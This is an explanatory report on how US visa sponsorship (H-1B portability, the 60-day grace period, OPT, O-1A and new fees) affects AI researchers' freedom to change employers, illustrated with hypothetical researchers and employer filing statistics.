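# Visa sponsorship and AI researchers' freedom to change employers

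## Which AI researchers depend on an employer for the right to stay?

In visa sponsorship, an employer, or sometimes an agent, supports a foreigner's permission to work in a country. In the United States, the sponsor files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to employ a named person in a specific job. If USCIS approves, that person may live in the country and do that job. When the job ends, the person usually loses their ground for staying.

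Many AI researchers work under some form of visa sponsorship, because American companies and universities recruit from all over the world. Sponsorship matters in a particular way for researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because they may want to leave an employer they think is pursuing the wrong methods or behaving recklessly. Their immigration status determines whether they can do so without also leaving the country.

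### Visa, status and permission to work

People use "visa" to mean a travel document, a legal status or permission to work. Strictly, a visa is the travel document, a stamp that a consulate puts in a passport so that the holder can ask to enter the country. Status is the legal condition on which the holder may stay after entering. Only some statuses come with permission to work, which may cover any job or only one. An engineer in San Francisco whose visa stamp expires needs a new one only if she travels abroad and wants to return. But if she loses her sponsored job, a stamp that is valid for several more years will not preserve her status.

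A sponsored worker who resigns loses a salary, as a citizen would, and before long also loses the right to remain. A US rule in force since 2017 gives the worker a grace period of up to 60 days to look for a new sponsor, apply for another status or prepare to leave. In October 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had proposed abolishing the grace period but had not yet done so.

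A researcher often passes through several immigration statuses. For example, someone who comes from India to do a doctorate in machine learning at an American university will probably get her first permission to work after graduating through Optional Practical Training, a scheme that allows one to three years of work in the field of the degree. She qualifies through her degree, so no employer has to petition for her.

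When that time runs out she will usually need an H-1B, the temporary status for jobs that require a specialized degree. Most employers compete for 85,000 new H-1B places a year by registering candidates for a government draw. The draw used to give everyone equal odds, as *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) explained when a change was still a proposal. It now favors candidates with higher pay. According to Business Today, USCIS received 211,600 registrations for fiscal year 2027, down from 343,981 the year before. Universities, nonprofit research organizations and some similar bodies are cap-exempt, so they can hire on the H-1B without entering the draw.

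If a researcher is already well known in her field, her employer may seek an O-1A, a temporary status for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual cap. The National Law Review advises AI professionals that USCIS looks for sustained recognition in the field and that a legitimate job offer is critical. An O-1 stay usually lasts up to three years, and USAFacts' *What is a visa?* notes that the holder can extend it a year at a time without limit, as long as she still qualifies.

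A green card, or permanent residence, ends dependence on an employer because it lets the holder work for any employer or for none. Getting one can take years, and the applicant normally has to maintain a temporary status in the meantime. McKenzie (2026) reported in *USCIS Green Card Memo Creates Uncertainty* that a May 2026 USCIS memo may make it harder to complete the process without leaving the country.

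Britain's Global Talent visa, by contrast, has no sponsoring employer who could end it by withdrawing support. The government grants it to the individual, after an endorsement or a qualifying prize.

### Four moves

How free a researcher is to leave an employer depends on where they want to go. Four moves are common enough in AI to consider separately.

1. To another AI company. The new employer generally has money and immigration lawyers, and files its own petition. It may even prefer someone who already holds an H-1B. Maxine Bayley, an immigration lawyer at the firm Duane Morris, described clients doing this in Bodley (2026), *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring*. They had turned to transfers from other companies because a transfer did not trigger the $100,000 fee that the administration put on certain H-1B petitions in September 2025.
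2. To a nonprofit research group. A nonprofit can sponsor too, and some are cap-exempt. But many are small, and for a small organization one petition is a noticeable expense and an unfamiliar piece of work.
3. To independent work on a grant. Here there is money but no employer. A foundation that pays a researcher's living costs for a year has not thereby become her sponsor.
4. To an organization of her own. The founder needs a sponsor at exactly the moment when the only candidate is a body that she is still setting up.

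The fee in the first of these is currently blocked. A federal judge in Massachusetts vacated it in June 2026, and the government appealed. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that court orders still prevented its collection in late October. Bayley was speaking before that ruling, and only from her own experience as a lawyer. Still, the incentive she described favors sponsored researchers who are already in the country, because anything that makes it more expensive to bring in someone from abroad makes them more attractive to rival employers.

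The figures people usually quote about immigrant founders are encouraging, but they count birthplace and don't show what immigration status each founder held when the company began. *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the 42 US companies on the 2025 Forbes list of leading AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. It names Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among them. A founder who already had a green card or citizenship faced no immigration obstacle. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) gives a slightly more relevant count from 2023, when 18 of 43 top AI companies had a founder who first came to America as an international student. This shows that people who start on a temporary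 status do found AI companies, but not how long they had to wait.

### How many leading researchers trained abroad

The closest thing to a census of leading AI researchers records their degrees and employers but not their immigration status. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, compiled it by sampling researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 and 2022 at NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference. MacroPolo used the country where each researcher earned a first degree as a rough proxy for country of origin.

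*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports on a 2019 sample of 675 researchers. Among those working at US institutions, 31 percent had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from Europe and India. About 69 percent had therefore earned that degree abroad.

Two newer studies repeat the exercise for the conference of December 2025. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) uses a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Of those at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had an American first degree and about as many had a Chinese one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total. Its headline figures are worldwide, but the American share can be calculated from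 them. People with US first degrees made up 13 percent of the sample, and 89 percent of them worked in the United States, which comes to about 11.6 percent of the sample. Everyone working in the United States made up 34 percent. Dividing 11.6 by 34 shows that about 34 percent of those working in the United States had an American first degree, almost exactly The Economist's figure.

The two studies agree less on how many of the rest come from China. A Paulson Institute study put the Chinese-educated share of top researchers at US organizations at 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points since then, which would make the share about 42 percent, compared with The Economist's 35 percent. The difference matters because green card waiting times depend on country of birth. It does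 not change the broader finding that about two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country.

Two-thirds is probably well above the share who depend on an employer, because many researchers settle in the US. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors. Many could have obtained green cards or citizenship in that time, though the study tracked their jobs and not their immigration status. The two-thirds figure also leaves out some researchers who do depend on an employer, since a foreigner with a bachelor's degree from a US university counts as American-trained but may well be on an H-1B.

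Conference data also give an incomplete picture of company staff. The Economist points out that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories that publish little, though staff lists occasionally show who works there. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants educated abroad, and seven were natives of China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These 11 star recruits don't represent a typical workforce. The Economist examined a larger group of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

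University figures suggest that the AI researchers who depend on an employer to stay are mostly young, and that a new hire is much more likely to need a sponsor than a colleague fifteen years older. According to the National Foundation for American Policy's tabulation of a federal survey, international students made up 90,570 of the 113,633 full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities in 2023, or 80 percent. These students have neither citizenship nor a green card, and most who stay will need a sponsor once their post-study permission runs out. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found a lower share of non-citizens among PhD graduates in AI-relevant fields, nearly half, but that figure excludes master's students and covers a different set of subjects.

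In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69 percent of US-based researchers said that the visa and immigration issues facing foreign researchers and students were a serious problem for doing high-quality AI research. The question was about research in general, so the answers are not direct evidence about changing jobs.

### Filings, approvals and people

Most of the widely circulated figures for H-1B staff at particular companies are not counts of staff. News reports often use certified labor condition applications, because the Labor Department publishes them every quarter with job titles and pay. In a labor condition application, an employer commits itself to a wage and working conditions for a job. The Labor Department must certify the application before the employer can petition USCIS for an H-1B worker. USCIS may then deny the petition, and even if it approves, the person may not start work.

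WBAP's *New DOL Data* (2026) reports 830,710 certified H-1B positions in the Labor Department's release for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, nearly ten times the number of new places under the annual cap. One reason is that employers file for many purposes besides hiring someone new. MyVisaJobs' *Openai, Lp* lists extensions, changes to an existing job, changes of employer and amended petitions, and states that a filing does not guarantee an approval or a hire.

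The rate at which certifications turn into approvals varies, even for new employment applications alone. Figures from the National Foundation for American Policy allow a comparison of the two numbers at five large technology companies.

| Company | Applications certified for new employment, first nine months of fiscal 2025 (approximate) | Petitions approved for initial employment, all of fiscal 2025 |
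|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,700 | 4,644 |
| Google | 4,000 | 1,050 |
| Meta | 1,800 | 1,555 |
| Apple | 1,700 | 823 |
| Microsoft | 1,200 | 1,394 |

Google had nearly four certifications for each approval, so an estimate of its new H-1B staff based on certifications would have overstated the number by a factor of about four. Microsoft had fewer certifications than approvals, which is possible because the approvals cover three more months and USCIS records them by decision date.

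Deciding who works in AI is also difficult. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, uses fiscal 2024 approval records obtained under freedom of information law. It counts 811 people whose petitions list an AI-related job title and 232 with technical jobs at small companies that specialize in AI. These add up to 1,043, though the report gives the total as "nearly a thousand" and the share as 1.12 percent of the year's approvals. The count excludes university researchers and presumably also misses researchers at Google or Meta whose petitions list their job as "software engineer". The National Foundation for American Policy used a broader definition, treating more than 80 percent of the five companies' certified applications as connected to AI, which includes ordinary software developers. The true number of AI researchers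 must lie between the two counts, probably nearer to EIG's.

EIG also found that almost four in five new H-1B holders in AI had completed their education at American universities, compared with 52 percent of all new H-1B holders. That fits the path from doctorate to post-study work to H-1B. The typical sponsored AI worker has therefore already spent years in the country, and has friends and perhaps a family there, by the time her right to stay depends on an employer's petition.

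The most recent figures for the leading AI developers are for certified applications. Business Today, citing an analysis by Business Insider, compared the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March 2026) with the same quarter a year earlier. Certifications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, and from 641 to 765 at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI runs on. They fell by 64 percent at Google and 30 percent at Amazon.

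Anthropic's 490 percent rise is less dramatic than it looks because it started from only ten applications. A fast-growing company will also file more applications even if foreigners make up the same share of its new hires. A longer series for OpenAI also shows a steady rise. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an immigration-services company's tabulation of Labor Department filings, lists 28 H-1B applications of all types in 2023, 96 in 2024, 165 in 2025 and another 165 early in 2026.

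USCIS data show 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries at Anthropic for fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to Rahman, who was reporting on the company's stock market filing and its warning about visa actions against staff. The figure doesn't measure how many H-1B holders work there now. Bickerton (2026) explains in *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* that USCIS totals can cover both new and continuing employment, including extensions. One researcher may therefore be counted when Anthropic hires her and again when it extends her stay. Some of the 219 will have left or received green cards. The figure also excludes Anthropic staff on O-1 visas or post-study permission, and it covers all occupations without separating researchers from other staff.

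No count of O-1 holders by employer appears to be public, a serious gap because the O-1A suits the senior researchers whom AI companies compete to hire. The State Department issued 19,457 O-1 visas in 2024, up 57 percent from 2013, according to USAFacts, but that total covers every field, including the arts. Manifest Law, an immigration law firm, notes that the visa figures also include renewals and new stamps for people who already hold O-1 status and need to travel, so they cannot show how many O-1 holders live in the United States. A researcher who switches to O-1 status without leaving the country would not be counted until she travels abroad and needs a visa to return.

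### Safety nonprofits

Nonprofits that work on AI safety file few applications to sponsor foreign workers. Ellis' *Center for AI Safety* lists two H-1B applications in 2025 and three in 2023 for the San Francisco research group. Ellis' *Future of Life Institute* lists seven from 2022 to 2025, four of them in 2024 and one in each other year, for an organization that works mainly on policy and advocacy. Neither organization has any filing on record for PERM, the labor certification with which most employer-sponsored green cards begin. These counts are a vendor's tabulations of Labor Department filings, not the department's own totals, and may include extensions or changes for the same person.

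Six of the twelve applications were for technical or investigative work: two research engineers, three AI engineers and an "AI safety investigator". The others were for policy and management jobs. Twelve applications are too few to show whether the two organizations avoid sponsorship or have few staff who need it. Employees who have green cards or work from abroad would not appear in the H-1B data.

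The H-1B filings show that the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have both sponsored people, so moving from a company to a safety nonprofit is possible in principle. Pay may still be an obstacle. The median salary in the filings was $120,000 at the Center for AI Safety and $99,682 at the Future of Life Institute, against $285,000 at OpenAI. The lottery for new H-1B visas now favors candidates whose pay is high for their occupation, so a nonprofit that has to enter it and offers an engineer less than half of what OpenAI pays is likely to have worse odds.

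## What happens when a researcher on an H-1B resigns, is dismissed or changes employer?

A researcher on an H-1B can usually start a new job once the new employer has filed a petition for her, even before USCIS approves it. If she has already been selected in the annual lottery, she does not have to enter it again. But if she leaves or loses her job before another employer files a petition, current rules give her a grace period of at most 60 days, which the government proposed to eliminate in September 2026.

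Asha, a hypothetical researcher, studies the inner workings of language models at a large AI company in San Francisco. The company entered her in the H-1B lottery and she was selected. Her H-1B began on October 1, 2024, and is approved until September 30, 2027. In January 2027 she concludes that her team's safety work is badly misdirected, and she wants to leave.

### From job offer to decision

Suppose that another AI company wants to hire her. The change then takes five steps.

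1. The company offers Asha a job that requires a specialized degree. She doesn't need her current employer's consent, and she doesn't have to resign yet.
2. The company files a labor condition application, which the Labor Department normally certifies within seven working days.
3. The company petitions USCIS. Under the conditions in the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62W* (2016), it must do so before Asha's authorized stay expires.
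4. Asha leaves her old job and starts the new one, at any time after the company has filed.
5. USCIS approves or refuses the petition. An approval can last up to three years.

Portability, which Congress created in 2000, lets an H-1B worker start a new job once the new employer files a petition. Before then, the worker had to wait for the petition to be approved. The Department of Homeland Security wrote portability into its regulations in 2016. That rule, *Retention of EB-1, EB-2, and EB-3 Immigrant Workers*, quotes a Senate report on why Congress acted. Senators were worried about exploitation that resulted from "a specific employer's control over the employee's legal status".

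Asha can use portability only if she entered the country lawfully and has not worked without permission since. She must also still be in H-1B status when the new company files, or be waiting for a decision on an extension that an employer requested in time. People in other statuses can't use it, so a researcher on an O-1 or on post-study permission has to wait until her H-1B takes effect.

If USCIS refuses the petition after Asha has changed jobs, her permission to work for the new company ends. She may be eligible for the 60-day grace period if the refusal comes in May 2027, when her old approval still has four months to run, but not if it comes in October 2027, after that approval has expired. Moving early in an approval period is therefore safer than moving near its end. Asha can also wait for the decision before she resigns, and the new company can pay USCIS for faster processing.

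Asha may even change employers again while the petition is pending, but Temple University's *Portability of H-1B status* warns that if a worker's earlier status has expired in the meantime, the refusal of one petition can cause later ones to be refused too. If she travels abroad while her original approval is still valid, she can re-enter the country with proof of that approval, a receipt for the new petition and a valid visa stamp. Once the original approval has expired, she can re-enter only after the new petition is approved.

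### The six-year limit and the annual cap

A worker can normally spend a total of six years on an H-1B, and changing employers doesn't reset the limit. Asha's six years end on September 30, 2030, although she can reclaim days she spent abroad. An employer that hires her in 2030 can employ her on the H-1B for only a few months, compared with more than three years if it hires her in 2027, unless she is far enough along in a green card application to qualify for extensions.

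The law reserves 20,000 of the 85,000 places under the annual cap for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Employers register candidates in March, petition for those USCIS selects, and can employ them from October 1.

Since February 2026 USCIS has weighted the H-1B lottery by pay. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation and area. A registration is entered once at the lowest level and four times at the highest. Pay is compared within an occupation, so a well-paid junior engineer may still rank below a senior one in the same city.

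USCIS counts a worker against the annual H-1B cap once, so she can then move between companies for the rest of her six years without using another place. The cap therefore makes it harder to get a first H-1B at a company, but hardly matters to a researcher who already has one.

Whether a new employer is exempt from the H-1B cap matters a great deal to researchers who began at a cap-exempt employer. The exemption covers universities, nonprofit and government research organizations, and nonprofits affiliated with a university. A nonprofit that claims the exemption through a written affiliation agreement has to show that contributing to the university's research or teaching is "a fundamental activity" of the nonprofit. The Department of Homeland Security chose that wording in 2016 because commenters objected that "primary purpose" was too strict. Since January 2025, a similar test has applied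 to independent research nonprofits. A nonprofit that runs experiments on AI models has a plausible case for exemption, while one that mainly lobbies for legislation probably does not.

### Four moves on an H-1B

Asha's move to another AI company is the easy case. She follows the five steps, does not have to enter the H-1B lottery and loses no income between jobs.

A move to a nonprofit research group works the same way. The nonprofit doesn't need to be cap-exempt, because USCIS has already counted Asha against the cap, and she can return to a company later without entering the lottery. But the nonprofit has to pay her the going wage for the occupation and area or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. She therefore couldn't join a new safety group for a token salary until it raised money, as an American colleague could.

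Suppose Tomás does similar research at a university. The university hired him on an H-1B outside the cap, so USCIS has never counted him toward it. In May 2027 a company offers him a job. That year's registration period is over, so the company must wait until March 2028 to register him. If USCIS selects him, he can start on October 1, 2028, 17 months after the offer. If it doesn't, he waits another year. Portability doesn't shorten the wait. A commenter asked the Department of Homeland Security in 2016 to let workers start such jobs before October, but the Department refused because the cap applies by fiscal year.

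He would face the same wait if a cap-exempt safety nonprofit had hired him instead of a university. The exemption makes it easier for a nonprofit to recruit someone straight from a doctorate, but harder for that person to leave for a company. Without waiting, Tomás can move to another cap-exempt employer, or keep his university post and take a part-time job at a company. He may also qualify for an O-1A, which has no cap.

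Neither of them could do independent research on a grant without an employer, because H-1B status allows them to work only in a job for which an employer has petitioned. If a foundation offered Asha $150,000 to pursue her own ideas for a year, a university or nonprofit could receive the grant, hire her and petition for her. She could start work as soon as it filed the petition. She would still depend on a sponsor, but the new one might give her more say over her research.

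If Asha wants to found an organization, it can petition for her once it legally exists. A rule in force since January 2025 allows this even when she owns most of the organization, but limits the first approval and the first extension to 18 months each. The organization must have a real specialized job for her and enough money to pay the required wage. This is feasible for a startup with investors but difficult for a nonprofit whose founder hopes to raise money after leaving her job.

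Portability covers an additional job as well as a replacement, which gives founders a useful option. Immigration law allows Asha to stay at the AI company while her own organization petitions to employ her part-time, then resign once it can support her. However, her employment contract might forbid this, and an employer is unlikely to welcome a staff member who is building a rival.

### Leaving with no new employer

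In all of these moves, Asha has a new petition before her old job ends. She may not have one if the company dismisses her without warning or if she resigns in protest before looking for other work.

Before 2017, an H-1B worker was generally out of status the day after the job ended, as Manifest Law explains. A 2016 rule introduced a grace period, effective January 17, 2017. It lasts up to 60 consecutive days, or until the worker's authorized stay expires if that comes sooner. It covers H-1B workers, O-1 workers and several other groups. Workers can use it once in each approval period and can't save unused days for later.

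The grace period covers resignation as well as dismissal. Fragomen's *United States* (2026), a bulletin from a large immigration law firm, says so explicitly. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) also treated voluntary and involuntary departures alike, though the agency has since archived that page as out of date. However, an employer must offer to pay the reasonable cost of an H-1B worker's journey home if it dismisses her early, but not if she resigns.

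If Asha's last day is January 15, 2027, her 60 days end on March 16. By then a new employer must have petitioned for her, or she must have applied for another status or left the country. A petition filed in time lets her stay beyond day 60 while USCIS considers it, and portability lets her start the new job at once. Until a new employer files, she may not work, even for a business of her own. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security considered allowing people to work during the 60 days and decided against it.

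Sixty days is a short time to find a research job. People who commented on the draft rule asked for 90 or 120 days and said that recruitment often takes eight to 12 weeks. Sixty days is about eight and a half weeks, and the new employer needs one or two of those to get the labor condition application certified and prepare the petition. Asha therefore has about seven weeks to get an offer. A well-known researcher might manage that easily at a large company with immigration lawyers, but a small nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone might not be able to act fast enough.

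The period is not guaranteed either. USCIS decides whether to grant it when it considers the next petition, so Asha finds out only after she has relied on it. In 2016 the department said the period could be shortened or refused for reasons such as unauthorized work, fraud, security concerns and criminal convictions. Fragomen reported in September 2026 that refusals had been rare until recent months but were becoming more common.

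### The proposal to abolish the grace period

On September 11, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed removing the 60-day grace period for every group that has it. The comment period closed on November 10, and the existing rule remains in force until the department publishes a final rule with an effective date. In September, Jeff Joseph of Manifest Law expected that process to take at least a few months.

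The department's main argument is that abolishing the grace period would restore what the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) calls "a direct relationship" between a person's status and the job for which the government granted it. The department also wants to reduce its workload. By its count, officers potentially had to assess whether the grace period applied in more than 1.9 million petitions and applications from the start of fiscal 2018 to May 2026, or roughly 220,000 a year.

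In a comment dated November 6, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the department to withdraw the proposal (Shen, 2026). The Chamber argues that the law lets the department set the conditions of a foreigner's stay and does not require people to leave the moment they lose a job. The department used the same power to create the grace period. The Chamber also objects that the 1.9 million figure counts filings that might have needed a check, and does not show how long the checks took or how many filings needed more than a brief look.

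Abolition might even create work. Shen expects workers who lose their jobs to apply at once for visitor status so that they can stay lawfully. Today a new employer's petition is enough, but USCIS would then have to approve the visitor application before it could decide that petition. Other cases would go to immigration courts or consulates abroad.

The Chamber has an interest in the outcome, since its members want to hire people whom other companies have laid off, and it gives no figures for the extra filings it predicts. But its criticism of the 1.9 million figure is sound, because a count of possible checks doesn't measure how much time the department would save. The argument about purpose is harder to settle with evidence. Even a short grace period will seem an anomaly to someone who believes that a work status should end with the work, but not to someone who wants workers to be able to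 change jobs, since it helps make that possible.

The proposal would change nothing for Asha if her new employer petitions before her last day. She would still have portability and could still move to another company, a nonprofit, a host for her grant or her own organization. But the new employer would always have to file the petition before she left her current job.

If a researcher on an H-1B resigned on January 15 with no grace period, she would be out of status on January 16. A company that wanted to hire her a week later could still petition for her, but she could no longer start work as soon as it filed. She would probably have to leave the country, wait for approval, get a new visa stamp if hers had expired, and return. De Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*, reported that the government would consider some workers in this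 position immediately removable. Fragomen thinks deportation proceedings may be more likely for H-1B and O-1 workers than for some others, because their employers must tell the government promptly when a job ends.

The change would be hardest on people dismissed without notice, because they can't wait for a new employer to file before they leave. Asha can delay her resignation until her next employer has filed, though she would spend a few more weeks in a job she dislikes. Staff would understand this risk even if their employer never threatened them.

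### Whether the new fees touch a change of employer

Since September 2025 the government has imposed or proposed three large charges that affect researchers at different points in their careers. The table shows how they apply to Asha and Tomás, assuming both stay in the United States and keep their status, and to a new graduate of an American university who gets post-study work permission and then an H-1B at a company.

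| Charge | Status | Asha: company to company | Tomás: university to company | New graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for H-1B workers coming from abroad | Imposed September 2025, struck down June 2026, renewed September 2026, collection blocked | No | No | No |
| $103,265 for petitions under the annual cap | Proposed August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $70,000, then $30,000, for post-study work permission | Proposed October 2026 | No | No | Yes |

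The $100,000 H-1B charge doesn't apply when a researcher moves from one San Francisco company to another, because it restricts entry and she is not entering the country. *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), President Trump's proclamation of September 19, bars H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their petitions come with the payment. It also directs Homeland Security to restrict decisions on unpaid petitions for workers "currently outside the United States".

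The wording left some doubt about whether the charge would apply if she later went abroad and came back on the new employer's petition. USCIS removed most of that doubt in its guidance of October 20, 2025, *Presidential Proclamation on Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). If USCIS has extended a worker's stay inside the country, the charge does not apply when she later travels abroad and returns. It does apply if USCIS refuses the extension because she has fallen out of status, or if an employer petitions for someone who is abroad without a valid H-1B visa.

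If the grace-period proposal left Asha with no grace period after losing her job, she could quickly be abroad or out of status. A new employer would then have to pay an extra $100,000 to hire her, if the courts allowed the government to collect it. Neither measure alone would make an ordinary transfer expensive, but together they could leave small organizations unable to afford to hire her after a single badly timed dismissal.

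In September 2026, the president extended the H-1B fee to September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The courts are currently blocking the renewed fee (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal published on August 25, would add $103,265 to every petition under the annual cap, wherever the worker lives, to help fund the immigration system. The fee would not apply to transfers like Asha's, because USCIS has already counted her under the cap. It would apply to Tomás's move to a company. He already faces a wait of up to a year and a half and a lottery he may lose, and the company would also have to pay the fee. A large AI developer might pay it for a researcher it badly wanted, but most startups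 would not.

The fee would be added to all others. If both charges were in force, a company hiring someone from abroad under the cap would owe $203,265 before ordinary filing costs.

Changes to the required wage could affect more job changers than either fee. The 2025 proclamation ordered the Labor Department to revise the wage levels that H-1B employers must meet, and the August fee proposal lists a wage rule among related rulemakings. Every change of employer needs a new labor condition application, so higher wage levels would apply to Asha's transfer. They would barely affect a company that pays $285,000, but a nonprofit that pays $120,000 might no longer be able to lawfully offer her the job. The New Indian Express also reported an executive order in September 2026 that calls for closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans while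 using the H-1B.

### Starting on post-study work permission

Many junior researchers are still on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which in some respects gives them more freedom than an H-1B. A graduate on OPT can change employers without a petition if the work relates to her degree. In her first year she can also work for herself, so a grant for independent research is a realistic option. She can be unemployed for up to 90 days in that year, compared with 60 on an H-1B.

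Graduates in science and engineering can extend OPT by two years under stricter rules. The employer must have joined the government's system for checking workers' eligibility and must sign a training plan, which rules out most independent work. The graduate also needs to win an H-1B place before her work permission runs out, so she has a strong reason to choose an employer that will enter her in the lottery each March.

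The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), proposed on October 8, would charge $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any subsequent OPT. The department says it aims to combat fraud, strengthen the immigration system and protect American workers. If the two-year extension counts as subsequent OPT, three years of post-study work would cost $100,000. Adding an H-1B at a company, under the August proposal, would bring the total to $203,265, about 20 months' pay at the median salary in the Center for AI Safety's filings.

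A new graduate could avoid both charges by going straight to a cap-exempt employer, which can petition for her at any time of year and would not owe the cap fee. Universities and research nonprofits might then find it easier to recruit young safety researchers, but those researchers would be in Tomás's position as soon as they wanted to leave for a company.

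## Does an O-1 leave a researcher freer to move?

An O-1A would help Tomás, the university researcher, more than it would help Asha. It has no annual cap, so he could join a company without entering the H-1B lottery. Asha has already come through that lottery, and her H-1B lets her start a new job as soon as her next employer files a petition. She would lose that right if she switched to an O-1A.

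### Who qualifies

The O-1A regulation requires a researcher to be "one of the small percentage who have arisen to the very top" of her field (NAFSA, *8 CFR 214.2(o)*). A major international award such as a Nobel Prize can meet the test by itself. Without one, the petition must contain at least three of eight kinds of evidence.

| Evidence the regulation accepts | What an AI researcher might submit | Available if her work is confidential? |
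|---|---|---|
| Prizes for excellence in the field | A best-paper award at NeurIPS | Unlikely |
| Membership of associations that require outstanding achievement | Election as a fellow of a scholarly society | Unlikely |
| Published material about her and her work | Press coverage of a result | Unlikely |
| Judging the work of others | Peer review for a conference | Yes |
| Original contributions of major significance | A method that other researchers rely on | Yes, if someone can vouch for it |
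| Scholarly articles | Conference and journal papers | No |
| A critical role at a distinguished organization | Leading a team at a well-known AI company | Yes |
| High pay | An employment contract | Yes |

If the standard O-1 criteria don't suit an occupation, the employer may submit comparable evidence. It must also normally get a written opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field.

Three kinds of evidence are the minimum for an O-1 petition and don't guarantee approval. In its final rule in the Federal Register (1994), the immigration service stopped calling the list of evidence "standards" and presented it as types of evidence. An officer considers the whole petition and can refuse it if the three items are weak.

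USCIS guidance of January 8, 2025 added examples for people in emerging technologies, including AI, according to the law firm EIG Law's summary, *USCIS Updates Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*. The O-1 test is still hardest for young researchers, who are also the most likely to need a sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, an analysis of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, criticized the category for favoring people with major international awards or recognition, which few researchers have early in their careers.

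Commenters on *davekasten's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how many people could use the O-1 to escape trouble with the H-1B. One thought most readers of their comment would qualify. Another pointed out that many H-1B workers are engineers, while much of the O-1 test suits researchers better.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?*, reports that USCIS received 33,808 O petitions in fiscal 2025, about 64 percent more than in fiscal 2021, and approved 93.9 percent of those it decided. The figures include artists, athletes and their support staff. They cover only people whose case someone thought worth filing, so a typical AI researcher's chances are probably lower.

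O-1A extensions are limited to one year when a researcher continues the same work. A new employer's petition for a new project can cover up to three years, like the first approval, so a researcher who moves may get a longer approval than one who stays. An O-1A would also let Asha remain after her six H-1B years run out, even if she were still waiting for a green card.

### Starting a new job

Suppose Asha's coworker Lena has an O-1A. Lena can't petition for herself, and her status covers only the employer and the work in her current petition. On January 4, 2027, another AI company offers both Lena and Asha jobs.

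Asha can start once the company has filed its petition, perhaps at the end of January. Lena must wait for USCIS to approve hers. Under the rules in *O1 Visa*, a guide from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, people who join from another O-1 employer may start only after the approval notice arrives. The regulation makes an exception for professional athletes, but not for researchers. A traded player may play for the new team for 30 days while it prepares a petition, and then until USCIS decides.

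The ordinary wait for an O-1 was 14.5 months in November 2026, according to Espinoza Jaen's *O‑1 Visa Processing and Consular Wait Times* (2026), which bases the figure on the time USCIS took to complete 80 percent of O petitions. Colombo & Hurd's *O-1 Visa Processing Time* put the wait at about 11 months in March.

Employers can avoid most of this wait by paying for premium processing, which requires USCIS to act within 15 business days or refund the fee. USCIS's *Adjustment to Premium Processing Fees* (2026) set the fee at $2,965 from March 1, 2026. If the company takes eight weeks to prepare Lena's petition and files it on March 1, USCIS has until March 22 to act. She could then start about seven weeks after Asha. Without premium processing, she might wait until May 2028.

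USCIS can meet its deadline by asking for more evidence instead of deciding the petition, and a new period of 15 business days begins when the employer replies. The agency has also been missing its deadline more often, at least for the H-1B. Boundless' *USCIS Processing Delays in 2026* (2026), an analysis of the immigration company's own filings, found that since July, 38 percent of premium H-1B petitions that drew no request for evidence had taken more than three weeks, compared with 15 percent in the first half of the year.

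Preparing Lena's petition takes longer than getting a premium processing decision on it. Espinoza Jaen estimates that preparation takes one to six months or more, because the file can run to hundreds of pages. Lena can keep her current job and salary in the meantime, so the delay is bearable if she is leaving by choice.

Dismissal would leave Lena much worse off than Asha. Both have a grace period of up to 60 days under the current rule, but Lena's next employer would have to prepare a far larger petition in that time. Even if it filed on day 59, she couldn't work until USCIS approved the petition, whereas Asha could start the day after her new employer filed.

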